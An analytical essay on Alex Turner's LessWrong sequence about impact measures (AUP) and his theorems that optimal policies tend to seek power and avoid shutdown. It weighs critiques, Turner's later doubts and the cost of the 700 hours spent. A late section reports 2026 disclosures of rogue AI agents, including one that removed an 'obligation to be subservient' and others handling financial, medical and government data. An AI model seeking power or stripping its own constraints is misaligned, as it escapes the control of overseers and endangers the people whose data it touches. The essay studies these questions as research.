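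That figure doesn't follow from the formula printed beneath it. Under Turner's distribution, the chance that a reward falls below some value $x$ is $x^2$. The chance that going up to the dead end is optimal is therefore 1 minus the average square of what the other route yields. That average is about 0.49, so going up is optimal for about 51% of goals. The counterexample still holds because more than half of goals favor the less powerful state, but Turner is wrong to call them "the vast majority".

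The rewrite replaces the general claim with conditions under which most goals do favor power. If an agent cares enough about the future, and one action leads to more final outcomes than another, with none in common, then more goals favor the first action. In one tic-tac-toe position with random rewards for the final boards, a move that keeps the game going leaves five endings available and has a 50% chance of being optimal. The five moves that end the game at once have a 10% chance each. Similarly, if shutdown is one of 11 final states, an agent that has a random goal and cares enough about the future will prefer shutdown only one time in 11.

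Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that optimal policies tend to seek power if the environment has certain symmetries. Roughly, the larger set of options has to contain a copy of the smaller one. For every goal that favors something in the smaller set, swapping the rewards then gives a goal that favors its copy in the larger set. In the blog post's title, "often" had replaced "provably", but the paper's title didn't mention the symmetry condition.

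### Readers who didn't follow, and readers who went too far

ESRogs had a more general complaint about the factor of 2. Turner introduced the result with the words "this means that", as if the reader should see why, but the reason was a long proof in the paper. ESRogs would have been happy to take the step on trust if Turner had added a sentence saying it was difficult. Instead, ESRogs felt as though they had stopped understanding the post and found it hard to stay engaged.

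A commenter called Ofer, apparently the one who found the loophole in AUP, understood instrumental convergence very well as an informal idea. But Ofer had spent hours on the paper without understanding it, and didn't understand the post either. That made Ofer wary of presenting the work to outside critics. Turner replied that most people had grasped the important parts but "a few intelligent readers" had not, and offered to send Ofer a draft of the rewrite.

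The paper was still hard to understand after the rewrite. In 2021, a commenter who had spent more than 40 hours on successive versions counted about 19 non-trivial definitions and could not find a simple explanation of which environments the main result covered. Turner rejected most of the criticism but agreed that the paper needed to explain more clearly when its theorems applied.

Some of the commenter's objections went beyond clarity. The paper used Pac-Man as an example, and the commenter argued that the theorem's conditions would fail there if the ghosts moved at random. Running into a ghost right away leads with certainty to one particular final screen. If Pac-Man survives at first, no plan can guarantee a particular final screen, because the screen includes the ghosts' positions. The options open to a surviving Pac-Man would then contain no exact copy of immediate death, so the swapping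 argument wouldn't apply. If this is right, better writing would have made the theorem's limits easier to see but wouldn't have removed them.

Another reader wondered whether the results had persuaded people mainly because of how Turner framed them. He had shown that keeping one's options open tends to be optimal, called this seeking power, and concluded that it was bad. He could have used the same mathematics to conclude that AI agents will tend to avoid irreversible changes, since these close off options, and that sounds good. The reader suspected that people would then have agreed and felt reassured. Turner answered that an agent usually keeps options only to use them later, and that in a branching environment every policy ends in a final state with no options left. He agreed that people shouldn't change their minds too much because of the theorems, but for other reasons, such as the theorems'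 focus on optimal policies.

The reader had a point, since the theorems cover one agent in one environment. Turner noted in the rewrite that they don't prove that seeking power is bad for anyone else. The claim that it endangers people depends on the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which he hadn't proved.

Turner also noted that the results assume a finite world that the agent can see in full, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. He then asked readers to suppose they had good formal reasons to think that typing random strings would usually blow up their computer and kill them. You wouldn't then type your thesis on the grounds that it wasn't random, he argued, or type anything else until you understood what caused the explosions. This memorable analogy encourages readers to set aside the limits they have just read. The results don't establish whether trained systems behave like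 optimal agents with random goals, but the analogy makes it feel safer to assume that they do.

### Faults in the theory

John Wentworth, reviewing the post for LessWrong, called it excellent and thought its notion of power was basically correct, but he objected to its use of a Markov decision process as the model. Such a model treats the state of the world as a single object with no parts, which makes it hard to describe resources, two agents competing for the same resource, or an action that changes only a small part of the world.

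He preferred a model built from many connected variables. In a real-time strategy game, for example, players can create and destroy units and buildings, but over a long enough period, the amount of resources each side has matters most. Anyone who wants to control the distant future therefore has to compete for those few quantities. This model would explain *why* agents with different goals want the same things, whereas POWER only measures that they do.

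Turner promised a "crushing reply" and then wrote, "You're right." He compared his theorems to the Sylow theorems in algebra, which let mathematicians work out some of a group's internal structure from its size alone. Such results help someone who knows the size, but they don't explain where the size came from. He thought the field needed both kinds of theory.

In May 2023, Turner added a warning about a more serious problem to the top of the post. He called the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment." The post treats a reward function as the agent's goal. Turner now thinks this misdescribes training, where rewards strengthen whatever computations produced the rewarded behavior. A system trained this way needn't want reward or act optimally to get it, so a theorem about optimal policies is of little use for predicting what it will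 do. He expected the post to harm readers' intuitions unless they already understood this, and decided to put similar warnings on other posts in the sequence.

In October 2024, Turner wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop misleading people about how relevant optimal policies are in practice. He was still proud of the mathematics.

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that even a sound theorem of this kind would leave most of the case for catastrophe unproved. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he points out that an agent can keep its options open or avoid shutdown without pursuing power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he extends the criticism to informal arguments, observing that although money would help with many of his own goals, he wouldn't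 rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

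## Whether the effort was well spent

When Turner finished the sequence in March 2020, he wrote that it had taken him about 700 hours over about nine months. That is nearly 47 hours for each of the 15 posts, or seventeen and a half 40-hour weeks in total. The first post came out in late September 2019, so he had probably been working for about three months by then.

The 700-hour figure doesn't separate writing and drawing from research. Turner had finished the gridworld experiments before he started the sequence, but he published his first power-seeking theorems and the SafeLife results while it was coming out. If he counted that work, some of the hours went into research he would have done anyway, and the explanation took fewer than 700.

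### The funders' doubts

Turner thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI for funding. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a report on one round of grants, includes $30,000 for Turner. He was teaching to pay his way through his doctorate, and had applied for money to spend more time on alignment research. The grant therefore paid for his research in general, of which the sequence was one part.

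Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, admired the way Turner worked. Turner had reviewed maths textbooks in public, started on open problems before studying all the usual background, written up his ideas clearly and asked for feedback early. Habryka wanted many others to do the same. But he thought that impact measures were "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment, and he asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of that direction. He said he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, if researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about Turner's work.

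Turner responded by asking on LessWrong why people were pessimistic, and said he wouldn't use the discussion to argue back. He gave himself five minutes to list reasons of his own. One was that if people knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, the first developer to set the penalty too low or drop it would cause a catastrophe for everyone.

Other researchers had different worries. Turner quoted Paul Christiano, who expected people to lose control gradually as AI made the world faster and more complicated, and couldn't see what "low impact" would mean then. Abram Demski pointed out that an AI penalized for its impact still pushes hard toward a goal that may be wrong, so it may find a harmful plan the penalty misses. Daniel Filan thought running any important computer program would eventually change the weather and even which children are born, so a formula would need something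 close to human judgment to pick out the changes that matter. He suspected designers who could supply that judgment might as well teach the AI human values directly.

By 2021, Turner had lost much of his enthusiasm for using AUP on a transformative AI. He told AXRP that if developers had a knob for how much impact to allow, competition would lead them to keep turning it up, and someone would probably turn it too far. He also thought the approach did not address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its designers gave it.

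The first of these reasons was on the five-minute list, which Turner wrote before he published any of the sequence. It concerns how people would use an impact measure, so a better definition of impact could not have answered it. The case against the 700 hours is therefore stronger than a complaint made in hindsight. But some researchers whom Habryka trusted thought the direction was worth pursuing, and Turner could not have known in 2019 which objections would matter.

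### What the votes measure

In LessWrong's annual review, members vote on the best posts of the previous year. In the review for 2019, 88 people voted on 116 posts. The site's main ranking counted only the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma, the points users earn when others vote for what they write. The power-seeking post tied for 18th with one other post, and the opening post tied for 25th with three others. They were in roughly the top sixth and top quarter of a list that readers had already narrowed by nominating posts.

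LessWrong then printed both posts in *The Engines of Cognition*, a set of small books with essays by more than 30 writers. The essays came from those with the most votes in the review, according to *Book Launch*, the site's announcement, so the posts' inclusion is not a sign of quality independent of those votes.

The posts' karma gives a rough idea of how interest held up. On the contents page, the opening post has 97 points and the power-seeking post has 160. The five posts in the first part have between 54 and 73. In the third part, "How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?" and the post on scaling AUP to superhuman agents have 28 each, though the post on experiments, which also comes late, has 66. Some readers may have given up by the third part, or they may have kept reading but felt less able to judge technical posts.

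These votes show that a fair number of engaged readers valued the work, and that some still did a year later, but not whether those readers understood it or whether it was right. Turner later had to qualify the main claim of the most popular post. The post on the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which readers need to connect power-seeking to danger for people, has only 45 points.

In 2022, Turner looked back on his doctorate and listed among his mistakes that he had worried about upvotes, winning arguments and leaving himself open to criticism. Those worries would give a writer reason to polish his posts more than readers need, but Turner didn't say they were why the sequence took so long.

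### Turner's credences and later verdicts

Turner ended the sequence by stating how likely he thought some of its claims were. Besides the 70% for the catastrophic convergence conjecture, his estimates included these:

| Claim | Credence in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility theory describes how people feel impacted | 95% |
| The concept behind AUP prevents catastrophe, if the conjecture is true | 85% |
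| Powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary rewards generally produces agents that try to take over the world | 75% |
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for an extremely wide class of real-world tasks, with agents less capable than humans | 65% |
| There is a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe, as far as the choice of objective goes | 25% |

Turner's estimates of 70% and 85% multiply to about 60%, so he thought it more likely than not that an agent with no incentive to gain power would be safe in the sense he meant. He was much less confident that anyone could write the idea as a simple formula. The 75% estimate is hard to reconcile with his later view that training on a reward needn't produce an agent that pursues the reward.

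In 2022, Turner still believed that the sequence had "correctly inferred our intuitions" about impact. He called it beautiful and said he had loved making it. But he called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier.

Turner described one alternative use of the time. In the summer of 2019, while Turner was working on the sequence, Filan suggested that he put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner felt unready and told himself it would be better to read more papers first. He later decided that this was a rationalization, and that he had preferred problems with clear boundaries because proving new theorems felt good.

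His harsh verdict on AUP deserves some caution. Turner noticed that he felt worse about the older approaches after becoming optimistic about a different theory, even though he had no new, specific objections to them. He suspected that he had never had much hope for them and could now admit it. That may be true, but enthusiasm for a new project can also make an old one look worse than it is.

Victoria Krakovna, who had developed the rival measure of relative reachability, had also moved on from impact measures. She agreed that they weren't very useful for alignment "apart from deconfusion". That is a large exception here, because deconfusion was the aim of the first part of the sequence.

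Krakovna was more positive about the work on power. She thought others might build on it to design systems without power-seeking incentives, and she had often sent researchers at DeepMind to the power-seeking paper because a formal conference paper persuaded them better than older, informal arguments. Turner asked her to imagine someone saying that alignment might not have been solved without his work on power-seeking. He thought this didn't sound like something that would really happen, but she found it plausible. He conceded that it is easy to belittle a line of research this way. Even by Krakovna's account, though, the paper won over these researchers without help from the drawings.

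### "Quaint" problems and the agents of 2026

In October 2024, Turner wrote that the suggested uses of AUP now seemed quaint. He had expected AGI to come from agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, but it seemed to be coming from models that learn language and, with it, much of what people mean. A robot with such a model that knew its owner wanted a clean room would be unlikely to smash vases to finish faster, though it might break one by accident if it was bad at predicting the effects of its movements.

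Turner wanted AI agents to check with him before doing anything with a large impact, and he thought AUP might yet help train them to do so. He added that AUP might not be needed for this, since "maybe you just ask" and the agent checks with you "and everything is fine."

By 2026, AI agents clearly did not always behave as intended. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reported the first cases OpenAI published under a new disclosure framework. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". A month later, Forlini (2026) reported four more in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. These involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

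Turner's point about vases still holds, because a model can understand what people want and still do something else. The sequence's broader worry, that an agent will go beyond its task in ways its owners would object to, seems much less outdated than it did in 2024. That doesn't mean AUP would have prevented any of these incidents. To apply the formula, someone would have to estimate how each action changes what the agent could achieve across the computer systems it can reach, and decide what counts as doing nothing for an agent that is halfway through a job. Both problems were far smaller in the SafeLife experiments.

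Researchers still use the idea. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which generalises AUP, assumes that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the true goal too. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026) uses AUP mainly as a contrast. It objects that AUP protects the agent's own options and does so through an added reward, whereas the new proposal first rules out actions that would harm the person in the agent's care and only then lets the agent pursue a goal. The objection is reasonable, since no term in AUP's formula refers to people. Two such papers show that AUP led to further research, but they fall far short of showing that it works for a wide class of real-world tasks, a claim to which Turner gave 65%.

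### The case for explanation as research

The best general defence of Turner's 700 hours is an earlier article, *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017). It argues that a research field is harder to learn when earlier researchers haven't explained their ideas well. Olah and Carter call this missing work "research debt", by analogy with software that programmers write quickly and have to untangle later. They call doing the work "distillation", and argue that it can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, because a good explanation often changes the idea. They also think that someone who can't explain an idea well often doesn't understand it as well as they could.

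Their economic argument is that an author explains an idea once, while every reader pays the cost of understanding it. If explaining takes $a$ hours and each of $N$ readers needs $b$ hours, the total is

$$a + bN$$

and with enough readers it is worth raising $a$ to bring $b$ down. Olah estimated that saving one second for each of the 100,000 or more readers of his average blog post would save about 30 hours.

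By this estimate, Turner's work would make up for the time it took if it saved 700 people an hour each. If it helped only the 88 voters in the review, it would have to save each of them about eight hours. But Turner didn't try to minimize $b$. The timed exercises in the first part add at least 21 minutes for readers who do them all, and he wanted readers to spend that time because he thought they would understand more. The estimate also leaves out any effect the writing had on Turner's own thinking, and it assumes that the idea is worth understanding, since saving readers time is much less useful if they later have to unlearn the theory.

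John Wentworth made a more practical case in *Call For Distillers* (2022). After working out the rough maths for one of his results, he had needed about two months to explain it, and he still didn't think the explanation was very good. He wanted specialists to take over some of this work. Some would explain published research independently, and others would work with a researcher and write up ideas as they developed. Both would need to invent good examples and find the intuitive story behind the maths.

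Many people took up distillation over the next few years, partly through contests and training programmes. A reviewer of Wentworth's post later wrote that some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh", so the word "distillation" in a title had become off-putting. The reviewer attributed this to distilling being highly skilled work that most of these writers were still learning. Wentworth came to agree with a critic that his call hadn't addressed the main bottleneck. The sequence avoided this problem because its author already understood the ideas, had some talent for drawing and was willing to test his examples on people, and a field can't get many more sequences like it just by asking for them.

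Turner's next theory gives some evidence of what happens without that effort. In 2022, he and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which describes people and AI systems as having many drives that different situations activate, instead of one fixed goal. Turner wrote in 2024 that they never got far into the most interesting parts because they had "underestimated the work needed to explain the initial intuitions". He thought many readers still hadn't fully understood his argument about reward. This is only his diagnosis, and a theory can also fail to catch on because people understand it and disagree.

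### The case for results first

Turner drew a second lesson from shard theory that counts against the style of the sequence. He wished he had set out his claims as a plain list of propositions, because a list is easier for others to criticise and makes it easier for an author to notice his own mistakes. He did some of this in the sequence with a table of credences, but it comes at the end, after 14 posts of stories and drawings. Putting the table at the beginning would have helped readers who wanted to know exactly what he was claiming, though it would have spoiled the exercises.

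At the end of 2022, Turner gave up theory for experiments. He wanted to have a concrete effect while AI was moving quickly, and he was tired of arguing on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had also persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. As Turner remembers it, Critch told him to do something other people didn't know how to do, show them, and explain the theory when someone asked how he did it.

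Turner and his colleagues soon found they could change what a neural network does by adding a "steering vector" to its internal activity as it runs. In their first example, a simulated mouse in a maze stopped heading for the cheese. They then used the method to change the tone and topic of text from language models. Turner says dozens of papers followed in 2023 and 2024, although he tried and failed to raise the benchmark scores of Google's Gemini models this way.

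Critch's advice fits a technique better than a definition. Anyone can see the mouse turn away from the cheese, but there is no comparable demonstration that impact means a change in what people can attain. AUP is a technique, so Turner could have followed the advice there by putting the SafeLife results near the front. Readers were probably interested in those results, since they gave the SafeLife post more karma than any other in the third part.

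Carefully illustrated explanations are hard to keep producing, as shown by Distill, a journal for such work and for interactive articles that Olah helped to run. When Distill (2021) announced a hiatus, its volunteer editors said that several of them had burned out. They had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article, in addition to the author's own work. Turner spent about as long on one of his posts. The editors had hoped that a journal would earn such articles academic credit, but decided that it made little difference to most institutions. They thought the main obstacles were the effort required and the rare combination of scientific and design skills. They expected most authors to publish this kind of work themselves in future, as Turner had done.

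### Whether AI makes this cheaper

The Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) addresses the problem that Distill tried to solve. It describes how research communication moved from printed manuscripts to PDFs and interactive web pages, and offers a hopeful prediction that new interfaces and technologies will help close the gap between what researchers write and what readers understand. It doesn't measure how much time such tools save an author.

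Image generators have made pictures easy to produce. For *The Engines of Cognition*, the production teams used an early version to make about 60 pictures for each essay from variations on a written prompt, then picked one. But those pictures were decoration, and an artist who hadn't read the essay could have made them. Turner's argument depended on the marbles being at the right distances and in the right shades, and someone first had to think of using marbles.

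Turner didn't record how he divided his time, so we can't tell how much of it a good image generator would have saved. If drawing took a third of it, the rest of the work would still have taken about 470 hours. AI would most clearly have saved time on the full text version, which he promised readers but never finished. A current model could draft it from the images in minutes, leaving Turner to check it.
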